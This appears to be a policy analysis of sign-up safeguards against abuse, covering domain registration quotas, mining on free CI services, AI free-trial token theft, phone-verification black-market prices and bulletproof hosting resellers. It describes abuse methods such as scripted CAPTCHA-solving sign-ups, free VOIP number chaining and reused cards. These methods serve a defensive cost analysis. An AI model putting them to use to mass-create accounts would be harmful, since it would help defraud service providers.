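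The 40-day comment period ended in late September 2026, and the working group planned to begin reviewing the comments at ICANN's meeting in Bali in October. At that meeting, the governments' committee asked for the checks to be in force before the next round of new top-level domains goes live, but its communiqué contained no formal advice to ICANN's board. The working group still has to finish its final report, which then needs approval from the GNSO Council and the board. The Business Constituency's *BC Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report* (2025) predicted that enforceable rules would probably take two years or more.

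### Making new customers earn automated ordering

Registrars begin associated-domain checks only after they have evidence of abuse, when there may already be victims. The proposed API safeguards would apply before the sale. Under the wording in *Friendly amendment to the Motion*, which Jen (2025) sent to the GNSO Council, new accounts would face friction before getting access to high-volume registration tools, until they had established trust. The case for this rests partly on INFERMAL's uncertain estimate for APIs.

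The Council approved this process in the same vote but postponed its start until progress on the associated-domain checks and the available resources allowed (GNSO Council, 2025). CircleID's *ICANN87 in Bali Puts DNS Abuse and New gTLD Implementation in Focus* lists a session about it on 19 October 2026, but the Council does not appear to have convened a working group yet. So nobody has decided how many domains count as high volume, or how a customer would earn trust.

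A limit on how many domains a new account can register would be effective only if the registrar could recognise one buyer behind many accounts or make new accounts expensive. If the limit had been ten domains, the buyer of the 10,848 .bond names would have needed 1,085 accounts. At ten cents per account, that would have added only about $109 to an $8,100 bill for the domains. At $2 per account it would have added $2,170, and at $50, $54,250.

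GoDaddy's 2024 limit on its API shows how hard it is to define trust. Customers qualify by holding enough domains or paying for a membership, and a criminal with real money can do either without revealing anything about themselves. An honest customer with one domain might have to pay for a membership or move to another registrar. GoDaddy sold 586,799 malicious domains in the year after the change, but no earlier count uses the same lists, so the effect of the change is unknown.

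Attackers who already leave domains idle for months could do the same with accounts to get past a waiting period. The wait would also not restrict established customers, who may include the largest criminal buyers. And if each registrar decided for itself whom to trust, those that profit from bulk sales would have an incentive to trust their best customers quickly.

Registrars have practical objections. GNSO Council's *Recommendation #2* acknowledges that some bulk registrations are legitimate. EuroDNS's *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, by a co-chair of the registrars' group on abuse, says registries and registrars are reluctant to negotiate another contract so soon after their last one. Both are better arguments for careful thresholds than for leaving the tools open to everyone. A new web agency could start with a small quota and ask for more, while a criminal would need the full volume from many accounts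 at once.

Part of the problem for civil-liberties groups is a shortage of people to take part. NCSG, which represents non-commercial internet users at ICANN, opposed two separate processes because it could not staff both at once. Running them one after the other partly solves this. A more lasting concern is that registrars may treat an identity check as the easiest proof of trust, which would harm anonymous publishers in the ways already seen in China and Denmark. A limit on volume would avoid most of that harm if anyone could still buy a few domains without proving their identity.

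The rule would also need to cover web pages as well as APIs, because a script or an AI agent can order through the same page as a human customer. A quota on the number of domains per customer, however they order, would be harder to avoid.

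## Free cloud trials and cryptocurrency mining

Companies that gave away computing power often set a quota for each customer, and cryptocurrency miners got around the quotas by opening thousands of accounts. Some companies then asked new users for a payment card, and others stopped offering free computing. Staff at GitLab, which hosts software projects, reported that the card check had helped against mining, but mining was rising again within four months.

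### Why free computing attracts miners

A computer mines cryptocurrency by performing huge numbers of calculations, which occasionally earn new coins from the currency's network. A miner normally pays for the hardware and electricity, which can easily cost more than the coins are worth. On a free cloud account, the provider pays for both, so any coins are profit, however inefficient the mining.

Miners usually target continuous integration (CI) services, which build and test a program each time a developer changes its code. Mining is hard to recognise there because a CI service has to run whatever code the customer supplies, and legitimate jobs can also use a lot of computing power. *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, by the CI provider LayerCI, links the abuse to the rise in the total value of cryptocurrencies from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. One LayerCI user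 was mining on several CI services at once and would have earned $77 a month at the peak price that April. Another earned only about $2.50 a month from each running copy of the mining program, but LayerCI estimated that 60 copies would match a full-time wage in Vietnam.

Mining on free accounts costs the provider far more than the miner earns. In *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, written for the security company Sysdig, Morin (2022) estimated that a miner would need several thousand free GitHub accounts to earn $137, apparently the price of one Monero coin. The same computing would have cost a paying customer about $103,000, or roughly $750 for each dollar mined. GitHub probably lost less than that, because its prices include a profit margin and some of the machines might otherwise have been idle.

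The estimate also implies that a miner earns very little from each account. Morin valued the free computing on one GitHub account at $15 a month, so $103,000 corresponds to about 6,900 accounts, each earning two cents a month. Mining at that rate is profitable only if a new account costs less than two cents for each month it lasts.

Other campaigns were less wasteful but still very inefficient. The web host Netlify traced one that ran in several waves between September and November 2024. Its wallets had received about $6,500 since 2021, while the computing cost an estimated $20,000 to $30,000 in each active month. If it was active for twelve months in all, providers lost $37 to $55 for each dollar mined. The campaign signed up with about 3,200 variants of just 46 email addresses, so limiting each address to one account would have had little effect unless the provider recognised the variants.

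LayerCI argued that the only lasting solution was for cryptocurrencies to stop rewarding computation. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped in September 2022, but miners on free accounts could still mine dozens of smaller ones that rewarded computation.

### PurpleUrchin: 130,000 accounts

Morin named one mining operation PurpleUrchin in October 2022, after Sysdig had found more than 30 of its accounts on GitHub, 900 on the CI service Buddy and 2,000 on Heroku, which runs customers' web applications. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operation and reports that the group had opened more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Morin values one month's free allowance on services other than GitHub at $7 to $10,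 so if each Heroku account had used up a month's allowance, the computing would have been worth between $700,000 and $1 million.

At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. If Unit 42's total is nearly complete, the group cannot have kept up that pace for much more than a week, because only about 30,000 accounts were on services other than Heroku.

Software handled the whole sign-up, filling in the form, solving an image puzzle meant to stop bots and retrieving the confirmation code from an email inbox. Unit 42 did not test how often the puzzle-solving worked, but judged from the number of accounts that the process was very effective. The group used ordinary scripts and simple image analysis, so the puzzle added almost no work to creating an account. A miner using a current AI agent could presumably automate the same forms with much less preparation.

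The group also used services that bill customers after use, and left without paying. Unit 42 is highly confident that some of these accounts had fake profiles and card details, and suspects that some cards were stolen. One of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190, though it thinks others could have been much larger.

At Morin's ratio, $190 of computing would produce about 25 cents in coins, which would hardly pay for a stolen card. Perhaps the group used each card for many accounts, or mined more efficiently than Morin assumed. Morin was also puzzled by the low returns and suggested that the operation might have been a trial run for mining more valuable coins, or an attempt to take control of a small cryptocurrency. Neither report has direct evidence of either motive.

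### Measuring mining across CI services

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robbery on DevOps*, looked for mining across the industry. A mining program has to be given a wallet to receive the coins and a mining pool (a group that shares work and rewards) to join, so the researchers searched GitHub repositories and the logs of CI services for these details. They found 1,974 cases on 11 mainstream services and grouped the cases into 30 campaigns. Some mining jobs had run for as long as 33 months.

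Li and colleagues estimated that the 30 campaigns earned more than $20,000 a month in total. That averages about $670 per campaign if all were active at once, although a few large ones may have earned most of it. The search would have missed miners who hid their wallets, as PurpleUrchin did, so it probably undercounted the cases. The revenue estimate could be too low for the same reason, or too high because a wallet may also receive coins mined elsewhere.

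The researchers also built a defence that adds short delays to CI jobs. The delays hurt miners much more than a developer waiting for a test, because miners have to finish a stream of tasks under time limits. In their evaluation, mining became unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary jobs took less than 10% longer. The defence reduces what a miner earns from an account instead of raising what the account costs, so it works even if accounts are free, and honest users do not have to identify themselves. It would not stop someone who wanted the free computer for another purpose, such as hosting a phishing page.

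### GitLab asks for a card

GitLab tried to stop mining while still offering free computing. It first cut the free allowance to 400 minutes a month. According to its notice to users, another 1,000 minutes cost $10, so each account's allowance was worth $4 a month.

From 17 May 2021, GitLab also required new free users to enter a valid credit or debit card before running jobs on its machines. GitLab (2021) said it would check the card with a one-dollar authorisation but never take the money. The company called this requirement imperfect but expected it to reduce abuse.

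GitLab's *Add "Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse"*, a staff proposal from September 2021, reported that the card requirement had "helped mitigate" mining, but that abuse was rising again because some miners were using one card to validate many accounts. GitLab had not stored any card details that could link those accounts. A $10 stolen card used to validate 500 accounts would add only two cents to the cost of each. Staff proposed storing the card's last four digits, its type and the time of validation. GitLab now rejects any card associated with a banned user, according to GitLab's *Identity verification*.

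Public projects may have been another weakness. GitLab had given them a very large allowance to support open-source software. In July 2021 it set a quota for new public projects of 50,000 minutes, which was 125 times the ordinary allowance and would be worth $500 at GitLab's price for extra minutes. In November GitLab (2021) announced quotas for older public projects, except those of members of its open-source programme. GitLab has not reported how much of the renewed mining took place in public projects, but miners would have had good reason to prefer them.

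GitLab no longer requires a card from every new user. In April 2022 it introduced risk scores, and GitLab (2022) said they had reduced mining but gave no figures. Everyone now confirms an email address. Medium-risk users may also have to verify a phone number, and high-risk users a card. GitLab's *Instance Resiliency* acknowledges that most anti-abuse measures add friction for users, and says the company keeps many details confidential so that abusers can't study them. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the checks work.

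### What honest users lost

People who would not or could not give GitLab a card lost free use of its machines, including for features such as automatic testing, though they could still connect their own computer. Hahnfeld (2021), in *Changes to GitLab CI, again*, told fellow contributors to an open-source project that newcomers could still report problems, comment and submit code without a card. The loss was therefore smaller for someone who wanted to fix one bug than for a student with no card and no spare computer.

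GitLab's phone check is unavailable in some countries, including China, Pakistan and Vietnam. Users there who cannot verify a phone number have to use a card or ask support staff for help.

Nobody seems to know how many honest users gave up on signing up because they were asked for a credit card. GitLab's *Test moving credit card verification as a requirement of namespace creation* describes a test that would ask half of new users for the card earlier and compare how many in each group completed sign-up, but it contains no results. Even a clear drop would have been hard to interpret, because it would have included miners as well as honest users.

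Some providers withdrew free computing instead. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* reported in May 2021 that the CI services Travis CI and Sourcehut planned to end their free plans because mining was slowing the service for paying customers. Microsoft had already stopped giving free computing to open-source projects through Azure Pipelines, and directed free users to GitHub, which it owns. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, after telling customers that managing fraud and abuse was taking an extraordinary amount of effort. Honest users on those plans had to pay or move their applications elsewhere.

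Volunteers faced the same problem at freedesktop.org, which hosts open-source projects. *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only, v2* recounts several attempts at mining in June 2022. The same attackers returned in March 2023 and compromised all the machines that ran users' jobs. Freedesktop.org then restricted free computing to recognised projects, so newcomers had to belong to one to get access.

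None of these providers appears to have published figures on mining before and after the change. Ending a free plan ends mining on that plan, but the miners can move to other services, and PurpleUrchin was already using several at once. Its GitHub sign-ups peaked in the month that Heroku's free plans ended. This could mean that the group moved its mining from Heroku to GitHub, but Heroku's plans lasted until 28 November, and Morin had exposed the operation in October, so the group may have needed new accounts anyway.

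Charging a small fee does not necessarily stop mining either. An engineer at the CI service CodeShip told The Record that miners sometimes paid for cheap accounts and ran them at full capacity, because this cost much less than renting the same computing from Amazon. A flat fee deters miners only if the computing it buys is worth less to them than the fee.

### Free trials of AI services

By 2026 thieves were also targeting free trials of AI services, which let customers use a model up to a limit measured in tokens (small pieces of text). According to Fortune (2026), Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, said that token thieves made up one in six new sign-ups at AI companies. They use the tokens themselves or resell them.

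Thieves can resell AI trials, which makes the trials much more valuable to them than free CI minutes. In Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent Native World*, Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, describes a large AI company that spent $25 on model use for each trial. Only 4% of trial users became paying customers, so the company spent $625 on trials for every customer it gained. Most of the other trial users never intended to pay.

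At Morin's ratio, a miner would turn $25 of computing into about three cents. A thief who resold $25 of model use at half price would make $12.50. A check that added $2 to the cost of an account would therefore end the mining but still leave the thief a profit of more than $10.

Stripe's figures all show trial abuse growing rapidly, but at different rates. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that the company's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in the previous November. Sands describes a fourfold rise over six months, while Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* quotes Stripe as saying that abuse more than doubled in six months. The periods may differ, and detections also rise when a detector improves or more companies use it. Stripe sells the detector, so it benefits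 from concern about the problem.

The increase is probably real, because GitHub saw one too. On 10 April 2026, GitHub stopped new trials of Copilot Pro, its AI coding assistant, after what it called a significant rise in abuse, though it gave no figures (GitHub, 2026). Three days later it paused the trials already running, so honest users had to pay or switch to the more limited free version. Later that month GitHub also paused new sign-ups for several Copilot plans, but it did so to protect service quality for existing customers, not because of abuse (GitHub, 2026).

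Stripe's detector, Radar, now assesses customers when they sign up rather than when they pay. It considers the device, whether the email domain is new or temporary, and whether the same card has been used for trials that led to successful payments. Lin and Wang report that it blocked more than 550,000 high-risk trials at four AI companies in two months, preventing an estimated $4.4 million in losses, or about $8 per trial. Subscription Insider later reported 3.3 million risky sign-ups in one month at eight companies.

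These figures count refusals, so one thief who tries twenty times may add twenty to the total. They also don't show whether blocked thieves moved to AI companies without such checks.

Radar probably blocks some honest customers. Lin and Wang give its accuracy as 90%. If one in six sign-ups is abusive, and Radar correctly classifies 90% of abusers and 90% of honest customers, then out of 600 sign-ups it would block 90 abusers and 50 honest customers. More than a third of those blocked would be honest. Stripe may set a stricter threshold for blocking, which would lower that share but let more abusers through.

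### Three uses of a payment card

Requiring a card can protect the supplier in three different ways, although companies often describe it as a single safeguard. The card can serve as proof of identity, the source of a deposit or a means of collecting a debt.

GitLab used the card as proof of identity. The cardholder's bank usually knows who the holder is, but GitLab learned only that the number was valid. A card check can limit accounts per person only if the supplier recognises reused cards, which GitLab initially could not do. Even then, one customer can use several stolen cards or obtain many virtual ones, which are card numbers issued for temporary or limited use. Some AI companies have banned virtual cards, but Sands says about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies on Stripe use them, so a ban turns away many honest customers.

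A supplier that requires a deposit takes the money first and stops the service when the balance runs out. It doesn't need to know who the customer is, because nobody can use more than they have paid for. However, a bank may later reverse a payment made with a stolen card. No miner would prepay $750 to earn a dollar, and a thief who resells tokens would first have to buy them at full price. GitLab's one-dollar authorisation was not a deposit, because the user never lost the dollar. Deposits do little to stop customers who profit from harming other people, such as the largest buyers of malicious domains, who apparently pay with their own money.

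Many cloud companies let customers use a service first and charge the card later. The charge fails if the card number is fake, the account is empty or the owner has cancelled the card. PurpleUrchin's unpaid bills are a small example. Losses can be much larger at AI companies, where, according to Sands, customers can use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing in a month, a day or sometimes an hour before a payment fails. A supplier can limit the loss by capping the unpaid balance or requiring customers to top up in advance.

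A prepaid balance also limits how much an AI agent can spend by mistake, but it does not identify the agent's principal to the supplier.

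## What a phone-verified account costs

GitLab asks some free users to verify a phone number instead of a card, and many other services ask every new customer to verify a phone number. The customer types in a code that the service texts to the number. Sellers offer throwaway numbers for receiving these codes, typically for less than 30 US cents each, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). At that price the check can be almost worthless, but in a few countries a number costs several dollars, which can be a real obstacle.

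### Why the black-market price is informative

The black-market price of an account is often a better guide to how well a sign-up check works than the number of fake accounts caught, because the supplier doesn't know how many the check misses. Sellers have to get past the check before they can sell an account, and competition should keep their prices close to what that costs them. The price is therefore a fairly direct estimate of *a*, the cost of a new account in the earlier formula. If the price suddenly drops, sellers have probably found a cheaper way past the check.

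Prices also depend on demand, so they are most informative when researchers can connect a change to something specific the supplier did. What is for sale also matters, because some sellers offer finished accounts, while others offer only a verification, in which the buyer fills in the form and the seller passes on the code.

### Google accounts and free phone numbers, 2013 to 2014

For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the prices of 14 merchants who sold Google accounts. They bought 2,217 accounts from seven of the merchants for $85 to $500 per thousand. Every account worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. The researchers also analysed 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

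Phone verification made accounts more expensive. Email accounts at Mail.ru and Yahoo sold for $5 to $8 per thousand, and the researchers put the price of phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times that of unverified ones.

Of the disabled accounts, 27% had American phone numbers, 22% Indian and 12% Indonesian. About a quarter of all the accounts used internet telephony (VOIP), which provides a phone number without a SIM card. Merchants had found a way to get these numbers almost free:

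1. A free texting service gave out a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA.
2. That number was enough to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's own telephone service.
3. Each of those five could verify five Google accounts.

Solving one CAPTCHA therefore gave access to enough phone numbers for 25 accounts. Human CAPTCHA solvers charged $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, so the phone numbers for 1,000 accounts cost about three cents. By comparison, a thousand SIM cards cost $140 to $420.

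The price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30% to 40% while merchants used this method. In January 2014 Google blocked the numbers that merchants could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other known VOIP numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Prices then returned to their earlier level.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) describes the link between cheap phone numbers and cheap accounts only as a correlation. Cheap numbers probably did lower account prices, because those prices fell when the free numbers came into use and recovered when Google restricted them.

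The merchants were still selling accounts in April, when the researchers bought another 2,478. The share verified through the main VOIP carrier, Bandwidth.com, had dropped from 80% to 12%. Merchants had switched to other numbers, including some from VOIP services the researchers had not seen before. Google had made accounts more expensive again, but the study does not show whether abusers bought fewer of them.

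Limiting each phone number to one account harmed honest users much less than blocking whole carriers would have. At the Indian and Indonesian carriers that abusers used most, 91% to 99% of users were honest, compared with 41% at Bandwidth.com. Blocking a carrier with 98% honest users would have shut out 49 honest users for every abuser.

### Several accounts on one number

Fewer than 30% of the phone numbers in Thomas and colleagues' sample were unique. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, used the study's prices to work out how much merchants saved by reusing numbers. Their model is close to the earlier cost formula:

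**cost per account = c + K/m**

*K* is the price of a SIM card, *m* is the number of accounts it verifies, and *c* is the attacker's other costs per account, such as an email address and a solved CAPTCHA. Maleki and colleagues put *c* at 0.57 cents and *m* at five, because phone numbers with at least five accounts made up 58% of the abuse.

An account costs about 9 cents when several accounts share a 42-cent SIM card, and nearly 15 cents when the buyer pays 14 cents for a single verification code. For 60 accounts, the total is $5.38 with shared SIM cards and $8.74 with a separate code for each account. If SIM cards cost only 14 cents, the 60 accounts cost $2.02. An estimate that assumes a new number for every account is therefore 1.6 to 4.3 times the cost with shared SIM cards.

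With SIM cards at 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number would remove the saving and raise the attacker's bill to $8.74, while a person with one account would pay nothing extra. Raising the price of a single code by a cent would instead charge the honest customer, because the attacker buys SIM cards rather than codes. The model leaves out people who have good reasons to keep several accounts on one phone, and a limit would affect them. Its prices are also more than a decade old, so the comparison between controls is more useful than the dollar amounts.

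### Sixtyfold differences between countries

The broadest price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* summarises the results from July 2024 to July 2025, which the researchers published in *Science* in December 2025.

The index began with 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. The researchers identified 17 sellers of verifications and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They use four at a time for the price index and keep others in reserve. A script collects prices and stock from each seller's API. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers with more verifications in stock.

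The table shows the average price of a verification in five countries. The last column is based on the earlier example of a $1 domain with a quota of five per account, assuming the phone check is the only cost of opening an account.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of a verification | Cost per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1.99 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1.65 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1.05 |
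| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1.02 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.02 |

The strength of a phone check depends on the price of a number from the cheapest country or carrier the supplier accepts, not on the average price. If a registrar accepted only Japanese numbers, its quota would nearly double the price of a domain for an attacker. If it accepted numbers from all five countries, the attacker would use a Russian or British one and pay two cents more.

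WhatsApp and Telegram are partial exceptions, with verifications that cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, compared with 8 to 12 cents for Meta, X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Amazon. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's number to other people, so a scammer who wants to pass as British needs a British number. Facebook users cannot see where an account was registered. Visitors to a website cannot see the phone number behind its domain or hosting account either, so verifications for registrars and web hosts are probably priced more like Facebook's.

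The researchers also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but showed no link to elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns were buying local numbers. This is plausible because buyers would need local numbers only on the two messaging apps, but nobody observed who the buyers were. If they are right, demand can raise the price even when the check has not improved.

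Verification for one platform can also be cheap because sellers make money on others. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost on popular ones such as Facebook, and almost anything they earn from the rest is profit. *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), a Malaysiakini article reposted by Malaysians Must Know the Truth, gives index prices for Malaysian numbers on 23 December 2025. The average was $0.40, but a verification cost $0.80 for the delivery service Lalamove and $0.01 for the chat service Discord. A small web host that allows one account per number would therefore not force an attacker to buy a SIM card just for that host.

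### How reliable are the prices?

The index records sellers' asking prices, but the verifications they sell may fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If each attempt costs eight cents and the seller charges for failures, a successful verification costs on average about 38 cents at the first rate and 9 cents at the second.

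Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers rented out for business use carry identifying data, and many platforms now refuse them. A number from an ordinary SIM card is much harder to distinguish from a normal customer's. Of the five sellers originally chosen for the index, the researchers suspected one of supplying virtual numbers and another of reselling other sellers' stock, so the averages mix products of different quality.

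For some services, a phone-verified account may cost nothing, because free websites publish the texts that arrive at shared phone numbers. *Sending Out an SMS*, by Reaves, Scaife and colleagues, found that people used these sites mainly to evade phone checks. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) reports that use of the sites had grown from thousands of messages a year to millions, and that even banks and governments were sending codes to the shared numbers.

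Another objection is that an account has little value if the platform soon closes it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, provide figures for testing this. They checked market prices for accounts in 2025, bought likes and comments from fake accounts, and counted how many of those accounts the platforms had removed after five weeks. Dividing the price by the share that survived gives a rough cost for an account that lasts:

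| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,800 |

An account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but a lasting account costs about the same on both. The last column is approximate because the accounts that delivered the likes may differ from those on general sale. Removals matter only to buyers who need an account for weeks. Phishing campaigns are usually much shorter, so the price at sign-up better reflects what a phisher pays for an account.

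The phone check is also only one of a platform's defences. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote software that used verification sellers' APIs to open accounts automatically. It worked on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook suspended the new accounts at once, even though Meta's verifications are among the cheapest in the Cambridge index. An AI agent could presumably buy a verification through the same APIs, so passing a phone check is not evidence that a human opened the account.

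Asking for a second code later might catch more fake accounts than making the first one harder to get. In Thomas and colleagues' data, abusers typically used a number for less than an hour, while honest users kept theirs for about a month. Many buyers would probably have lost access to the number by the time a second code arrived. Social networks already send such challenges to suspicious accounts because, as *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* explains, real users flagged by mistake can pass them and carry on. Sellers could rent out numbers for longer, but that would raise their costs.

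Using the Cambridge index's data, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2025 the lowest price of a verification rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for X and VKontakte, and did not change for TikTok. SMS-Activate, one of the four sellers in the Cambridge study, shut down on 22 December 2025, according to *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, a blog post by its competitor verifysms. This will make comparisons with 2026 harder, because if the index replaces it with a more expensive seller, the average price will rise even if no platform has improved its check.

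### Should people have to identify themselves to buy a SIM card?

A code sent to a rented number shows only that somebody paid a few cents for the number, not who they are, and the number can be traced at best to the seller. Some countries try to change this by requiring identification from anyone who buys a SIM card. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules, and argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. But the effect of the rules cannot be separated from the effect of expensive SIM cards using these two countries' prices.

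Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. Sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries, so anyone who didn't need a Russian number could buy one of those.

British operators now require customers to load a prepaid SIM card with money from a credit or debit card before it can receive texts, according to Stop Scams UK's *UK dismantles organised crime infrastructure in fight against fraud*. Criminals abroad had been using these cards only to receive verification codes, which was free. Stop Scams UK is an industry coalition whose members include the operators. One of them, BT, says that reported romance fraud using these SIM cards has almost disappeared.

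BT counted only fraud that used its own prepaid cards, so the fall is local at most, and the scammers may have switched to other numbers. The operators also began sharing blocked numbers with banks and social networks, which may explain part of the fall. The top-up rule leaves honest customers with more privacy than a register of SIM owners would, although people without a bank card may struggle to comply.

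In April 2025 Britain also passed a law against SIM farms, which are banks of devices that hold many SIM cards, but the ban did not take effect immediately. *Combatting mobile messaging scams*, from the telecoms regulator Ofcom, describes new rules for operators that will start alongside the ban. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that the operator VodafoneThree and the National Crime Agency have since found and disrupted some farms in a trial of shared intelligence. The average British price of ten cents mostly predates these measures, so a new average from the same sellers would help test whether they worked.

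Identification rules for SIM cards would also affect people who hide their number for good reasons. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) reports that thousands of Britons use temporary numbers to protect their privacy when shopping or dating online. It also reports warnings that the Russian and Chinese companies behind some of these services could harvest their data. These customers already risk their data to keep their number private, and a national register of SIM owners would make anonymity even harder. *Mobile phone Verification*, from the marketing trade body DMA, warns that stricter scoring of phone numbers could favour people with long phone contracts over those with prepaid cards.

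Criminals may also get around identity rules with false identities. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities that can pass identity checks sell for as little as $200. That is about 40 times the average price of a Japanese verification, so the rules would greatly raise an attacker's costs if each identity could verify only one account. But a single SIM card registered under that identity could verify accounts on 100 platforms, at $2 each. With ten SIM cards, the cost per account would fall to 20 cents plus the price of the cards, so an identification rule would also need a strict limit on how many SIM cards one person can register.

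## Renting servers through resellers, and identity rules for cloud customers

Many web hosts sell servers in bulk to resellers, who rent them out to their own customers, so the host may know only the reseller's name and not who is using the servers. Criminals have used resellers and other go-betweens to run scams from the networks of respectable companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and some researchers want similar checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to train a leading AI model.

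### How a reseller hides the customer

Bulletproof hosts are companies that host criminals and ignore complaints or help their customers get around them. The first ones ran their own networks, which other companies could block completely without losing much traffic they wanted. In 2017, Alrwais, Liao and colleagues reported in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* that many of these hosts had become resellers for ordinary hosting companies, where their criminal customers' sites sat among thousands of honest ones.

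Becoming a reseller takes little money or equipment. Software that handles sign-ups and billing costs $15 a month, and one person can run the business. When somebody complains about a scam site, many of the cheaper hosts pass the complaint to the reseller, who can move the site to a new address or to another host.

The researchers tested how closely hosts checked resellers by applying to two companies with an invented name and address and a working phone number. One company confirmed the number by text message, and the other required a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had a server from each, for $79 and $215 a month.

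The criminals vetted their customers more carefully. A Russian bulletproof host asked the researchers how they had heard of it and why they didn't speak Russian, then refunded their bitcoin because it suspected they were investigators.

Hosts sometimes record in public registers that they have passed a block of addresses to a customer. Alrwais and colleagues looked up 30,000 blocklisted addresses from July 2016 and found that 80% were in such blocks. Only 50 of the addresses belonged to networks reputed to be bulletproof, so blocking those networks would have achieved almost nothing.

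The researchers then trained software to recognise malicious blocks from the register entries and the domains that had pointed to each block. It identified 39,000. In tests, it found 98% of known malicious blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were innocent. Both percentages are based on a fairly small set of known examples. The method also works only if hosts record their resellers honestly, and the records of MaxiDed, a bulletproof marketplace, later showed that criminals' servers often had no such entry.

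### MaxiDed and its 394 suppliers

Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized more than seven years of its records. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019), in *Platforms in Everything*, used them to reconstruct the business. MaxiDed connected 14 outside merchants with 6,782 paying customers, and a typical sale went as follows:

1. A merchant copied a server offer from an ordinary host's website, raised the price and listed it on MaxiDed, often stating which kinds of abuse were allowed.
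2. A customer paid MaxiDed in advance, without knowing that the merchant existed.
3. The merchant rented the server from the host, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price.

Most of the merchants seem to have had no reseller agreement with the host, which would have seen them as ordinary retail customers. The researchers checked a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosts. For 76% of the servers, the public register did not show that the host had passed the address to anyone, so Alrwais and colleagues' software would have missed them.

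Over the years the merchants listed 56,113 server packages. Of these, 14,931 openly allowed some kind of abuse, but customers bought only about a fifth of those. Criminals therefore had far more servers to choose from than they needed, and competition kept prices low. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it did not. For a virtual server, which is a share of a physical machine, the medians were $35 and $25.

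Prices rose with the risk that the host would notice. In the table, each package appears under the riskiest activity it allowed.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Shut down early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Hiding traffic through several VPNs, hosting torrents | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
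| Link spam, gambling, unlicensed pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet for targets | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Faking the source of traffic, mainly to knock sites offline | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

Hosts shut down servers in the "none" group nearly as often as the rest, partly because some customers bought the cheaper packages and abused them anyway. A customer whose server was shut down early got no refund, but usually lost little paid time. The median loss in the riskiest group was six days. If that was typical, early shutdowns added about $6 to the average cost of a $174 server, which would hardly have deterred anyone.

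### Why no supplier was a choke point

MaxiDed's merchants rented from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers that customers bought, but the two largest merchants had only five of the fifteen in common, which suggests that none of the hosts offered anything essential. Pressure on the fifteen might therefore achieve little, since a merchant who lost one host could switch to hundreds of others.

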